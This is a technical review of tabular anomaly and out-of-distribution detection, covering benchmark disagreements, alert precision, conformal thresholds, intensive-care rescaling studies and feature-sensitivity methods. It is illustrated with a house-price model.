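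Differences in method could explain why only one of the two benchmarks found clear differences. Bouman and colleagues removed duplicates, averaged each algorithm's results over a range of settings and used only numeric tables. ADBench kept duplicates, used default settings and included tables made from images and text. The two benchmarks also used different statistical tests. *A Revealing Large-Scale Evaluation of Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Algorithms* warns that such inconsistent choices make published comparisons ambiguous.

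CBLOF's performance can depend heavily on its implementation. It had the best average among ADBench's unsupervised detectors but came last in the preprint, with a mean AUROC of 51.9%. The original CBLOF multiplies each distance by the size of the record's cluster, so an outlier in a tiny cluster can score lower than an ordinary record in a huge one. A variant without this weighting reached 74.1% in the preprint. ADBench used the default settings of the PyOD software library, which probably omit the weighting, so the two studies may have tested different algorithms under the same name.

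In the preprint, Bouman and colleagues also grouped datasets by which algorithms did well on them. Twelve datasets formed a "local" group, where the average distance to the nearest neighbours had the highest mean AUROC, 74.0%, and LOF reached 71.3%. On the remaining "global" datasets, the extended forest reached 82.4% and LOF only 60.3%. The grouping is partly circular, because the groups come from the results they are meant to explain. But two datasets that earlier researchers had built to contain local and global anomalies fell into the expected groups.

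The newest and largest comparison reverses part of this ranking. Ding, Klüttermann and colleagues (2026), in *MacrOData*, tested 14 methods on 2,446 datasets. The table compares four detectors across the two studies:

| Detector | Mean AUROC in the 2023 preprint | Average rank among 14 methods in MacrOData |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | 76.4% | 9.6 |
| kth nearest neighbour | 76.9% | 6.7 |
| One-class SVM | 72.3% | 8.2 |
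| LOF | 63.0% | 6.2 |

The training data probably explain much of the reversal. In MacrOData, the detectors learned only from ordinary records, whereas Bouman and colleagues trained them on all the records, including anomalies. Clean data help LOF, because no copies of an anomaly can serve as its neighbours. But clean data can hurt an isolation forest, which then can't measure how far a value lies beyond the ordinary range. This explanation is uncertain because the datasets also differ and MacrOData's ranks use another measure, the area under the precision-recall curve.

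The best classical method in MacrOData was EGMM, an ensemble of models that each describe the data as several overlapping normal distributions. Its average rank was 4.9, about the same as the best pretrained detector, but it was relatively slow. Neural networks trained separately on each dataset did worse than many classical methods. *ICLAD* (2026) also notes that deep detectors do not consistently beat strong classical ones on tabular data.

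If a team has carefully cleaned its training data, MacrOData's results are probably the better guide, and they favour EGMM, LOF or nearest neighbours over an isolation forest. If the training data may contain many errors, the results of Bouman and colleagues are more relevant, and they favour the extended forest.

### Benchmark anomalies and valid outliers

Ding and colleagues argue that ADBench mostly contains global outliers that resemble random noise spread across all features. Their evidence is indirect. Several methods that do well on ADBench, including one based on image-generation techniques, rank records by something close to nearest-neighbour distance. Such methods should do well if outliers are far from other records in many features at once. An error like record A's in a table with 100 features doesn't fit that pattern, because the other 99 values are correct.

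Many anomalies in benchmarks are just members of a class chosen to serve as the anomalies. ADBench treats negative reviews in the film-review dataset IMDb as anomalies, and all 14 unsupervised detectors had an AUROC between 46% and 51% on it. Nothing makes a negative review an unusual text, so these scores don't really show that the detectors failed. In the medical dataset Pima, 35% of the records count as anomalies, although outliers are supposed to be rare.

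Bouman and colleagues found two datasets, "skin" and "vertebral", where no detector had an AUROC above 60% and some scored below 40%. The class labelled normal was more varied than the outlier class, so they swapped the labels.

Ding and colleagues separate semantic anomalies, such as fraud or equipment failure, from statistical ones, which deviate from the rest of the data. A fraudulent payment may have ordinary values, and the mansion is a statistical outlier but not a semantic one. To find semantic anomalies, they searched millions of web tables for category values such as "fraud", "failure" and "defect", then checked the 2,907 remaining candidates by hand and kept 790 datasets. A detector that misses fraud in those tables might still find every area recorded in square feet.

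Some of their artificial data are more like errors in a model's input. For "measurement outliers", they increase the noise in one variable and let the effect spread to the variables that depend on it. A typing error doesn't spread this way. Entering a flat's area as 1,076 instead of 100 doesn't change the number of rooms.

*We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection* (2025) argues that detectors should be tested on scenarios that share the relevant characteristics of the application. For a house-price model, an engineer could take clean records that the detector has not seen and introduce likely errors, such as multiplying the area by 10.76 or dropping a digit. The share of these altered records that the detector catches is a better measure of how well it suits this model than its average score over 57 unrelated datasets. The test set should also include real mansions, to measure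 how many correct records the detector flags.

### How many alerts are right

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 1,000 are bad. A detector catches 95% of the bad requests and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It raises 950 correct alerts and 0.05 × 999,000 = 49,950 false ones, for a total of 50,900. Only 1.9% of the alerts are correct. At one minute per alert, checking them all would take about 850 hours a day.

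In general, if π is the share of bad requests, r the share of them that the detector catches and f the false alarm rate, the share of correct alerts is

πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but also misses more bad requests. To see the trade-off, suppose the scores of ordinary and bad requests follow two normal distributions of equal width. A detector that catches 95% at a 5% false alarm rate then has an AUROC of 99%, which is better than most results in these benchmarks. Other thresholds would give:

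| False alarm rate | Bad requests caught | Alerts per day | Correct alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 950 | 50,900 | 1.9% |
| 1% | 832 | 10,822 | 7.7% |
| 0.1% | 579 | 1,578 | 37% |
| 0.01% | 334 | 434 | 77% |

At the strictest threshold, most alerts are right, but two thirds of the bad requests get through. The best row depends on how the alerts are used. If an alert only adds a warning to a price, 10,822 alerts may be acceptable, but a team of three valuers probably couldn't handle even 1,578.

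### Setting the threshold with clean data

To control the false alarm rate, an engineer can set aside ordinary records for calibration, score them, and place the threshold so that only the desired share scores above it. These calibration records must be kept out of the training data because a detector usually gives lower scores to records it has seen.

Conformal p-values make this procedure exact. With n calibration scores s₁, …, sₙ and a new score s, the p-value is

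p = (1 + number of calibration scores ≥ s) / (n + 1).

With 999 calibration records, a new record that scores higher than all of them gets p = 1/1,000. If four calibration records score at least as high as the new one, p is 5/1,000. The detector flags a record when p is at most a chosen level α, such as 0.01.

A new record from the same source as the calibration records has a probability of at most α of being flagged. It is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 1,000 scores, so it has a 1% chance of being among the ten highest. This limit on false alarms holds for any detector and doesn't require normally distributed data, but it doesn't ensure that the detector catches any outliers.

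*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) points out that with n clean calibration records, p can never be smaller than 1/(n + 1). A false alarm rate of 0.01% therefore needs at least 9,999 such records. This limit also means that records A, B and C could all get p = 0.001 even though their original scores differ greatly. The mansion's low p-value means only that few ordinary homes are so unusual, and is not the probability that its record is correct.

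The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets, but a company has only one such set and uses it for every request. If the calibration scores happen to be low, the p-values of all new records tend to be too small (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*). With α = 0.01, the company's actual false alarm rate will usually lie between about 0.5% and 1.7% with 999 calibration records, and between 0.94% and 1.06% with 99,999.

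A team may care more about the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged records that are ordinary. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is a standard way to control it. For m records and a target rate q, the procedure sorts the p-values, finds the largest k for which the kth smallest is at most kq/m, and flags the records with the k smallest p-values. With 1,000,000 requests and a target of 10%, flagging 1,000 requests requires 1,000 p-values of at most 0.0001. Flagging a single request would require a p-value of at most 0.0000001, and so about ten million calibration records.

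A threshold keeps its false alarm rate only if new ordinary records resemble the calibration records. The technical condition is exchangeability, which means that the order of the records carries no information. Suppose the house-price company sets its Mahalanobis cutoff at 13.8, for a false alarm rate of 0.1%, and then expands to a region where homes average 160 m² and 5.6 rooms. If the spread and correlation are unchanged, about 6% of the region's ordinary homes exceed the cutoff, because it was calibrated for a different population.

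Errors in the calibration data have the opposite effect. If five of the 999 calibration homes have the same mistake as record A, a new copy of record A gets p = 6/1,000, so a check at 0.1% would let it pass. The company should inspect the highest calibration scores by hand but keep the records of real mansions, because deleting them would make the threshold too low for the homes it will receive.

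### What to do with a flagged record

The software-security foundation OWASP warns in *2. Threats through use*, part of its AI Exchange, that a model will probably give false results on unusual input, whether or not anyone intended harm. It advises detecting such input, logging it for analysis and optionally discarding it. It adds that attackers can design malicious input to look normal.

Rejecting the record is the simplest response. It stops the model from pricing record A at 2.2 million, but it also leaves the mansion's owner without a price. At a 5% false alarm rate, the service in the example would turn away 49,950 ordinary requests a day. Rejection is reasonable when no answer is better than a doubtful one and the customer can go elsewhere. In a hospital or a lending office, a missing prediction can do harm.

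Asking for a correction works well when the person who entered the value is still there to respond. A prompt on the form to check whether 1,076 is in square feet would let the owner of record A fix it in seconds. The mansion's owner would confirm 400 m². The software should not change the value by itself, because 1,076 m² could be correct if the record describes the converted warehouse. If another program supplied the value, nobody may be available to answer, so the alert should go to the team that maintains that program.

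Human review is probably the best response for record B, where a digit may be missing from 160 m², because a reviewer can use information that the detector lacks, such as a floor plan. But reviewers have limited time, so the threshold must depend on how many cases they can examine. They may also start approving everything if 98 of every 100 alerts are false.

The service can also fall back to a simpler model. This helps only if the simpler model doesn't use the suspicious value in the same way. A linear model is simpler than a neural network, but it gives record A a price of 2,222,000. A model that uses only the number of rooms could be

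price = 58,000 + 53,000 × rooms,

which follows from the earlier linear model if each home has the average area for its number of rooms. It gives record A 270,000, the correct prediction. For the mansion it gives 694,000 instead of 910,000, so the fallback makes a good record's prediction worse. For record B it gives 429,000. That is close to the 405,000 for a 160 m² home, but more than twice the 205,000 that the linear model predicts if the area really is 60 m². The service should therefore label a fallback price as less certain, and it needs some way to decide which feature to leave out.

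## Intensive-care models given rescaled measurements

In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) corrupted the inputs of models that use an intensive-care patient's first 48 hours of data to predict whether the patient will die in hospital. They did this to test whether a model becomes less certain when one of its inputs is absurd. If it did, a hospital could use the model's uncertainty as a warning and wouldn't need a separate detector.

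### One absurd value among 588

The experiment used two public datasets. MIMIC-III comes from one hospital in Boston and supplied 21,139 stays. The eICU dataset comes from many US hospitals and supplied 38,072. About 13% of the stays in each dataset ended in death.

Each stay has repeated readings of 14 measurements, such as heart rate, blood pressure, blood pH and scores for consciousness. Ulmer and colleagues summarised each measurement over seven periods (the whole series, and its first and last 10%, 25% and 50%). For each period they calculated the minimum, maximum, mean, standard deviation, skewness and number of readings, giving 14 × 7 × 6 = 588 features in total.

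They trained a logistic regression, several neural networks and several methods that combine many predictions, including ensembles. Most predicted death with an AUROC of 82% to 85%. For comparison they also trained two density models, an autoencoder and probabilistic PCA, which learn what the inputs look like and ignore the outcome. The test went as follows:

1. Pick one feature at random and multiply it by 10 in every test record.
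2. Calculate the model's uncertainty for the altered records and for the originals.
3. Calculate how well the uncertainty separates the two groups, as an AUROC.
4. Repeat with 100 different features and average the results.
5. Do the same with factors of 100, 1,000 and 10,000.

For most models, including ordinary ensembles, the AUROC fell as the scaling factor rose and ended far below 50%. Their predictions became more confident as the values became more extreme, as the theory of ReLU networks would suggest.

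The exceptions were the two density models and two of the methods that combine predictions. One of these methods was the anchored ensemble, which ties each network to its own random starting point during training. Ulmer and colleagues think this makes the networks disagree more where they have no data. The other, Bayes by Backprop, learns a range of values for each of the network's weights. It predicted death with an AUROC of only 61% to 63%, so its uncertainty about altered records probably came from having learned too little.

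### Distance works better than confidence

Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná (2023), in *Unmasking the Chameleons*, repeated the test on a larger scale, with 54,826 patients from eICU and 18,180 from MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the Boston data. They compared seven density-based detectors with 17 post-hoc detectors, which are added to a trained prediction model and use its outputs or hidden layers. They tried each post-hoc detector on a plain network, a ResNet (which has shortcuts between layers) and a transformer (which lets the features influence one another through attention).

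These are some of the AUROC values on eICU, in percent:

| Score | Factor 10 | Factor 100 | Factor 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network's own confidence | 40.5 | 27.1 | 14.2 |
| ResNet's own confidence | 49.4 | 35.1 | 16.8 |
| Transformer's own confidence | 50.9 | 55.8 | 71.3 |
| Mahalanobis distance in the transformer's hidden layers | 59.9 | 79.5 | 87.5 |
| Mahalanobis distance in the ResNet's hidden layers | 74.4 | 88.9 | 91.3 |
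| Autoencoder | 80.5 | 88.4 | 90.0 |
| Local outlier factor (LOF) | 84.4 | 89.4 | 90.5 |

At a factor of 1,000, the plain network was more confident about the altered record in about 86% of pairs. Reversing the score to flag the most confident predictions would catch more of these records, but it would make the score worse at detecting patients from unfamiliar care units. In the benchmark's test on those patients, reversing the score would have lowered its AUROC from 66.0% to 34.0%.

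The transformer, at least, became less confident when measurements were rescaled. Azizmalayeri and colleagues credit the attention mechanism, though they did not test this separately. The transformer's confidence is still a poor detector of such errors by itself. Its AUROC is close to chance for tenfold errors, and on MIMIC-IV it reached only 62.9% at a factor of 1,000. In a small example with two features, confidence still rose in some directions away from the data. The transformer was also the best of the three networks at predicting death, so good predictive performance does not guarantee that a model's confidence will reliably flag extreme inputs.

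Ulmer and colleagues had concluded that a prediction model's uncertainty scores were unreliable. Zadorozhny, Thoral and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications*, therefore advised hospitals to use density models. Azizmalayeri and colleagues later found, however, that post-hoc detectors could compete with density models if they measured distance from the training data, though those that relied on confidence did poorly. On eICU, measuring distance in the ResNet's hidden layers was slightly better than LOF at detecting thousandfold errors. For tenfold errors it was ten points worse, possibly because the hidden layers keep mainly what helps to predict death and lose other details of the input.

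### Why the average stays near 90%

No detector's average on eICU exceeded 91.5% at a factor of 1,000, even though a heart rate of 80,000 should be easy to detect. Azizmalayeri and colleagues don't explain this. A likely reason is that some of the original values were zero and stayed zero when multiplied by 1,000, so some of the "altered" records are identical to the originals.

Several of the features could often be zero. If a patient has only one pH reading in the first five hours, the standard deviation of pH over that period is zero. So is the standard deviation of a consciousness score that never changes. Software may also code one sex as 0.

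The published false alarm rates allow a rough check. Suppose that multiplication changes nothing for a share u of the features and that the detector finds every error in the others. The unchanged features have an AUROC of 50% and the rest 100%, so the average is

AUROC = 100% − 50% × u.

LOF's 90.5% then implies that u is 19%. If the threshold is set to catch 95% of the altered records, the detector would flag 95% of the originals for the unchanged features and none for the others. The average false alarm rate would be 0.19 × 95% = 18%, and the actual rate was 21.5%. On MIMIC-IV, the same calculation predicts 25%, and the actual rate was 27.5%.

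If the zeros were instead spread evenly over all features, 19% of the altered records would be unchanged in every trial. To catch 95%, the detector would have to flag 14 of those 19 points, and so 74% of the originals. The published rates are much closer to the first case. They suggest that LOF finds nearly all thousandfold errors in most features, while a minority of features hardly change when multiplied. Results for each feature would be needed to confirm this. (If the multiplication came after standardising, the unchanged values would be those at the feature's average.)

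### Tenfold errors matter more

A range check would stop many of the thousandfold errors before any detector saw them. These are invented but ordinary values for six features:

| Feature | Ordinary value | Times 10 | Times 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean temperature (°C) | 37 | 370 | 37,000 |
| Mean blood pH | 7.4 | 74 | 7,400 |
| Mean glucose (mg/dL) | 120 | 1,200 | 120,000 |
| Standard deviation of heart rate | 4 | 40 | 4,000 |
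| Skewness of heart rate | 0.3 | 3 | 300 |
| Number of glucose readings | 8 | 80 | 8,000 |

Even generous medical limits would exclude every value in the last column. In the tenfold column, only the temperature and the pH are clearly impossible. The others are valid outliers. A glucose level of 1,200 is rare but occurs in severe diabetic emergencies, and an irregular heartbeat could produce a standard deviation of 40.

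Errors that pass a range check are also likely to be harder to find. If temperatures have a standard deviation of 0.7 °C, a value of 370 °C is over 470 standard deviations from the mean, whereas a skewness of 3 may be only about three standard deviations from its mean. The benchmark's average for tenfold errors includes both kinds, so it probably overstates how well the detectors find errors that pass a range check.

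The average is already too low for routine use. To catch 95% of the tenfold errors on eICU, LOF had to flag 35.4% of the original records. If 1% of a hospital's records contained such an error, fewer than 3% of the alerts would be correct. Part of this false alarm rate comes from features that multiplication doesn't change. By the rough calculation above, the rate would still be about 21% without them.

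The test is in some ways harder than real life because it multiplies only one of 588 features, as a bug in the code that calculates that feature might. If a monitor reported every heart rate ten times too high, 28 features would change: the minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation in each of seven periods. A single mistyped reading also affects several features. If one of 48 readings is 800 and the rest are 80, the mean rises from 80 to 95, the standard deviation from 0 to 103 and the maximum from 80 to 800.

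In other ways the test is easier, because it only enlarges values, while a real unit error can also shrink them. Hospitals in some countries measure glucose in mmol/L, and 120 mg/dL is about 6.7 mmol/L. If a laboratory switched to mmol/L without notice, the model would receive 6.7 instead of 120. With a mean of 120 mg/dL and a standard deviation of 40, 6.7 is only 2.8 standard deviations below the mean, whereas multiplying 120 by ten gives a value 27 standard deviations above it.

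The altered records also contain no true extremes like the mansion in the house data. Zadorozhny and colleagues warn that a density model can flag patients with a rare outcome because its training data included few of them. In intensive care, these may be the patients who die, many of whom have extreme but correct measurements. A low false alarm rate among all patients could therefore hide a high one among the sickest.

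### Near and far patients

Both studies also ran tests on real patients who differed from those in the training data. Azizmalayeri and colleagues distinguish far-OOD patients, who come from a different dataset, from near-OOD patients, who belong to a group left out of the training data. For example, they trained on patients over 70 and treated younger patients as near-OOD.

LOF detected far-OOD patients well, with an AUROC of 96.5% for MIMIC-IV patients when eICU was the training data and 99.2% with the datasets swapped. The plain network's confidence had AUROCs of 51.2% and 13.4% respectively. Different routines for recording measurements might be enough to tell the hospitals apart, even if the patients themselves weren't very different, because the number of readings is one of the features.

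The detectors could barely distinguish the age groups, with AUROCs between 44% and 52% on eICU and between 47% and 57% on MIMIC-IV. The test counted a patient of 69 as an outlier but not a patient of 71, although their measurements may be almost the same. Azizmalayeri and colleagues acknowledge that the result may be due more to overlap between the groups than to the detectors. They don't think overlap explains the poor results for tenfold errors, where the altered values clearly differ from the originals.

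If a model is only meant for patients over 70, a rule on age is a better safeguard than any of these detectors. The same applies to any other limit that the hospital knows in advance and records in the data.

The best detector also depends on the kind of patient. When Zadorozhny and colleagues tested detectors on data from an Amsterdam hospital, a normalizing flow did best. This density model learns to transform the data into a normal distribution. It detected COVID-19 patients with an AUROC above 90%, while an autoencoder and probabilistic PCA were above 70%. But when Azizmalayeri and colleagues trained a flow on patients from a cardiac unit in MIMIC-IV, it usually scored patients from other units as more typical than the cardiac patients, giving an AUROC of 31.8%. The autoencoder reached 79.4%.

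### An altered record and a wrong prediction

The rescaling tests measure whether a detector can recognise an altered record. Neither study reports how much the altered values changed the predicted risk of death, which can't be inferred from how well the detector recognises them.

Suppose a logistic regression gives a patient a 10% risk, and the patient's mean heart rate is then changed from 80 to 800. If heart rates have a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 15, the standardised value rises from 0 to 48. With a coefficient of 0.3, the logit rises by 14.4 and the predicted risk is almost 100%. The risk would rise to only 10.4% if the coefficient were 0.001. A detector that uses only the inputs gives the record the same score either way. *General OOD detection via model-aware and subspace-aware variable priority* addresses this problem by using the trained model to identify which features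 matter.

Ulmer and colleagues' tests on real patients' data show that detection performance and predictive accuracy can differ widely. The last column leaves out Bayes by Backprop, which predicted poorly throughout.

| Patients missing from the training data | Could the methods detect them? | AUROC for predicting death |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency admissions (MIMIC-III) | Barely better than chance | 71–75% |
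| Newborns (MIMIC-III) | Yes | 34–47% |
| Patients from the other dataset | Yes, best with density models | 84–91% |

The newborns are the simple case, because the methods flagged them as unfamiliar and the predictions were worse than chance. For the emergency admissions, predictions were worse than usual, with almost no warning. A density model would have flagged the patients from the other dataset, even though the prediction models ranked their risks as well as those of familiar patients.

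Emergency admissions make up 87% of the MIMIC-III data, so leaving them out reduces the training set to roughly 2,000 stays. The predictions for these admissions may therefore have suffered from the lack of data as well as from the change of patients, though the danger for a doctor using them is the same in either case.

### Clinical studies since 2025

Researchers still use these tests. For example, *Advancing Out-of-Distribution Detection via Local Neuroplasticity (2025)* evaluates a new detector on the 2023 benchmark, including its rescaled features. Other recent studies test other kinds of error or examine the models' predictions.

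Lindenmeyer, Blattmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy AI in Healthcare*, applied transformers to the same 21,139 MIMIC-III cases. They compared an ensemble of eight networks with a model whose last layer approximates a Gaussian process, so its uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. Both predicted death about equally well. They then replaced a share of each patient's entries, from none to all, either with random numbers or with entries from other patients. They set the threshold so that each model flagged 30% of unaltered patients.

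| Replacement | Missed by the ensemble | Missed by the distance-aware model |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 1.62% | 0.615% |
| Entries from other patients | 33.7% | 22.3% |

The ensemble did much better here than the ensembles of 2020, but the random numbers were an easy test. They aren't valid entries for any measurement, so a schema would probably reject them. Entries swapped in from other patients would pass the schema, because each one is realistic and only the combination is odd, as in record B of the house data. When entries were swapped this way, even the better model missed more than a fifth of the altered patients at a very high false alarm rate. Some of those misses may be harmless, since swapping one normal heart rate for another hardly changes a record.

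In *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction*, Dam, de Bruin and colleagues (2025) tested whether unusual patients get worse predictions. They studied a model in use at three Dutch hospitals, which predicts whether a patient will return to intensive care or die within seven days of leaving it. The model used gradient boosting on 52 features. An autoencoder scored how unusual each of the 44,837 patients in the data was.

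Above the 99th percentile of that score, all versions of the model became less accurate. This supports using a high score as a warning, but the evidence is weak because one percent of the academic hospital's test set is about 30 patients, of whom only about two would have returned or died. At lower scores, the academic hospital's own model got worse as the score rose, while models from the other hospitals were less accurate but fairly stable. Without cardiac surgery patients, all the models performed about equally well, so the mix of patients probably explains part of the decline.

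Dam and colleagues also found an error that AUROC does not measure. Among cardiac surgery patients at the academic hospital, 2.2% returned or died. A model trained at another hospital predicted an average of 8.5%, almost four times the actual rate, yet it ranked these patients nearly as well as the local model did (AUROC 75.6% against 77.3%). The other hospital also treats many cardiac surgery patients, so they weren't a new kind of patient for the model. A detector might find nothing unusual in their measurements, because the difference was in how often such patients return or die. In the 2020 results, the models likewise ranked patients from the other dataset well, but the predicted risks could still have been too high or too low.

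Outside intensive care, Alom, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Clinical Classifier Robustness with Deep Representation Learning Based OOD Detection*, tested networks that identify tumours from chemical marks on DNA. They trained a network on sarcomas, gave it samples from brain tumours, and measured each sample's distance from the training data in a hidden layer. The best method had an AUROC of 97.5% and nearest neighbours had 97.4%. This agrees with the earlier finding that far-OOD patients are easy to detect from distances. But the Mahalanobis distance, the best post-hoc method in the intensive-care benchmark, reached only 60.7%.

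Alom and colleagues also collected 33 tumour samples that a classifier in clinical use had misclassified, all of types missing from its training data. Their method separated these from familiar samples with an average AUROC of 97.6%, and detected 95% of them at a false alarm rate of 6.5%. Unlike the rescaled heart rates, these samples are known to have produced wrong predictions. The test doesn't include misclassified samples whose tumour types were in the training data, which a detector based on distance from that data may well miss.

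## Finding the features the house-price model is most sensitive to

To find out how much an odd value changes a prediction, an engineer has to change the inputs and run the prediction model again. There are several standard ways to do this, and they can rank the same features differently because they serve three different questions:

- Which feature moved this particular prediction?
- Which feature matters most on average over the training data?
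- Which feature could do the most damage within the schema's limits?

The linear house-price model is a good test case because its sensitivities follow from its formula, price = 50,000 + 2,000 × area + 5,000 × rooms. Increasing area by one standard deviation (30 m²) raises the predicted price by 60,000, while increasing rooms by one standard deviation (one room) raises it by 5,000.

### Explaining one prediction

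The simplest method changes one feature at a time. For a record x and a typical value rⱼ of feature j, such as its training mean, the effect of the feature is

Δⱼ = f(x) − f(x with xⱼ replaced by rⱼ).

In record A, replacing the mistyped 1,076 m² with the mean of 100 m² lowers the predicted price by 1,952,000. The room count already equals the mean of four, so replacing it changes nothing, and the area explains the whole difference from the average price. The method needs one prediction per feature, plus one for the original record.

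Resetting one feature at a time can miss two features that have the same effect. Suppose another model adds 100,000 to the price if a home has more than 180 m² or more than six rooms. Record C, the real mansion with 400 m² and 12 rooms, meets both conditions. If the engineer resets only the area or only the number of rooms, the other feature still meets its condition and the model still adds the 100,000. Both measured effects are therefore zero, although the two features together add 100,000.

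A gradient, ∂f/∂xⱼ, measures the effect of a very small change in a feature. For a neural network, one backward pass gives the gradients for all features, which takes little more computation than a prediction. But a gradient describes the model only near a given record. The classifier that predicted whether a home would sell for more than 310,000 has a gradient of about 0.01 per square metre at 100 m², and about 10⁻²² at 1,076 m². The wrong area completely decided the classification of record A, yet area looks irrelevant from the gradient. A decision tree has a gradient of zero almost everywhere. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) points out that if a model's output jumps at a threshold far from the observed data, the gradient will be small at every observed record.

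Shapley values divide the difference between a prediction and the average prediction among the features. Let v(S) be the average prediction when the features in a set S keep the record's values and the others take values from the training data. With m features, the Shapley value of feature j is

φⱼ = Σ_S [|S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m!] × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all sets S that don't contain j. This is the same as adding the features one by one in every possible order and averaging the change when j is added. In the example with the 100,000 bonus, if the comparison is with an average home, the mansion's area and rooms get 50,000 each, because each triggers the bonus in half of the orders.

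For the linear model, the formula reduces to βⱼ × (xⱼ − mean of feature j), where βⱼ is the coefficient:

| Record | Average price | Area | Rooms | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (1,076 m², 4 rooms) | 270,000 | +1,952,000 | 0 | 2,222,000 |
| B (60 m², 7 rooms) | 270,000 | −80,000 | +15,000 | 205,000 |
| C (400 m², 12 rooms) | 270,000 | +600,000 | +40,000 | 910,000 |

Neither contribution for record B is alarming, because an attribution measures the effect of each value, not whether the values are plausible in combination. Exact Shapley values also require a lot of computation. Twenty features have over a million subsets, so software usually samples the subsets or uses a shortcut for a particular type of model.

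### Importance on average

Permutation importance measures how much a model's error grows when a feature stops carrying information:

1. Calculate the model's average error on a set of records with known outcomes.
2. Shuffle the values of one feature among the records and leave everything else unchanged.
3. Calculate the average error again. The increase is the feature's importance.
4. Repeat with several shuffles and average the results.

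As a formula, with a loss L such as the squared error and N records,

VIⱼ = (1/N) Σᵢ [L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ with xⱼ shuffled)) − L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ))].

Hooker and Mentch prove that for a linear model fitted by least squares, shuffling a feature increases the expected squared error by 2βⱼ² times the feature's variance. This gives 2 × 60,000² = 7.2 billion for area and 50 million for rooms, a ratio of 144 to 1. With 10,000 records, 50 features and ten shuffles, the method needs five million predictions but no retraining. It uses only values that occur in the data, so it never tests an area of 1,076 m² if no training home is that large.

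Sobol indices measure shares of variance instead of errors, so they don't need the true outcomes. *From Heat Stress to Perception* (2026), which applies them to models of how warm people feel, defines the first-order index as

Sⱼ = Var(E[f | xⱼ]) / Var(f).

The numerator is the variance of the average prediction as feature j changes. If area and rooms were independent, the variance of the price would be 60,000² + 5,000², and area's index would be 3,600 / 3,625 = 0.993. A second version, the total index, also includes a feature's interactions with other features:

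Tⱼ = E[Var(f | all other features)] / Var(f).

A common sampling scheme estimates both indices with about N × (m + 2) predictions, or 52,000 for m = 50 features and N = 1,000. A house-price model can make that many predictions quickly, but a slow simulation can't. *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (2025) therefore recommends Sobol indices only when there are enough model runs to build an accurate emulator, a fast approximation of the model. A company that buys scores from a supplier may be unable to run the model on inputs it chooses. *Learning Global Sensitivity Indices from Observational Data* (Vannucci, 2026) proposes training a substitute model on the available records and estimating the first-order indices from it.

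In the real house data, area and rooms are correlated, which changes what the first-order index means. Each extra room comes with 24 m² on average, so the average predicted price rises by 53,000 per room. The index for rooms rises from 0.007 to 0.68, and the index for area becomes 0.998. *Parametric Sensitivity Analysis* (2025) says that first-order indices can't add up to more than one, but that holds only for independent inputs. Here they add up to 1.68. The index for rooms is higher because the number of rooms helps predict the home's area. If someone mistypes the number of rooms, the area stays the same, and the predicted price still changes by only 5,000 per room.

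### When shuffling creates homes like record B

Shuffling the room counts can produce record B, a 60 m² flat with seven rooms. If the house data follow a normal distribution with a correlation of 0.8, about 10% of shuffled homes exceed the Mahalanobis cutoff of 13.8, compared with 0.1% of ordinary homes. The importance score therefore depends partly on predictions for combinations that almost never appear in the model's training data.

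Hooker and Mentch raised this objection and developed it further with Zhou in a 2021 version of the paper. In their example, shuffling a pregnancy column in a table that also records sex makes the model predict outcomes for pregnant men. They tested the effect with ten features and a known linear formula whose first five features had equal coefficients. When two of those five had a correlation of 0.9, random forests and neural networks ranked the two above the other three, and often above a feature whose coefficient was 20% larger. Linear models kept the correct order because their straight-line extrapolation matched the true formula.

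In a smaller test, the outcome depended only on x₁, but a second feature, x₂, was correlated with x₁. Forests trained on 200 records approximated the outcome well among the training points. But for unusual combinations of x₁ and x₂, some trees averaged records with a similar x₁ and others averaged records with a similar x₂. Shuffling x₂ therefore changed the predictions, which made x₂ appear important.

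That result correctly describes how the forest behaves, because a record with a mistyped x₂ would get a different prediction, even though it is wrong about the world. The objection is therefore strongest when analysts use importance scores to learn what drives house prices, and weaker when they want to know how a model will react to bad records.

Hooker and Mentch suggest three main remedies:

- Replace each value with one that is plausible given the record's other features.
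- Remove the feature, retrain the model and compare the errors.
- Shuffle the feature, retrain the model on the shuffled data and compare the errors.

In the house data, the first remedy would give 60 m² flats about 2.9 rooms on average, with a standard deviation of 0.6, so seven rooms would almost never occur. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) describes a simple method that predicts the feature from the others and adds a randomly chosen prediction error from another record. All three remedies require at least one extra model per feature, and they can change the conclusions. In data on hourly bike rentals, temperature looked important under ordinary shuffling but quite unimportant when the model was retrained after each shuffle.

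As a side effect, the remedies lower the scores of correlated features. For a linear model, they replace a feature's variance with the part of it that the other features can't predict. With a correlation of 0.8, that part is 36%, so area's importance falls from 7.2 billion to 2.6 billion. With a correlation of 0.99, it would be 2%, and area would score only 143 million, although an extra square metre would still add 2,000 to the price.

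In *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, Zhu and Apley (2025) consider this underestimation as serious as the extrapolation, partly because a correlation in the training data may not hold in future. Record A, for example, breaks the correlation between area and rooms because its area is wrong and its room count is not. Their alternative changes a feature in small steps, measures the effect of each step on records that already have similar values, and adds up the effects. In a linear model, area's importance is then 60,000² whatever its correlation with rooms. The method stays close to the data and needs no additional models.

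Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, instead improve the first remedy. They convert each feature to a normal distribution by rank, shuffle only the part that the other features don't predict, and convert the result back, which keeps the new values within the observed range. In the ten-feature example, the correct importance by their definition is 0.033 for a correlated feature and 0.176 for an uncorrelated one with the same coefficient. Zhu and Apley would want the two scores to be equal, so the dispute is mostly about whether importance should mean a feature's unique information or its direct effect on the model.

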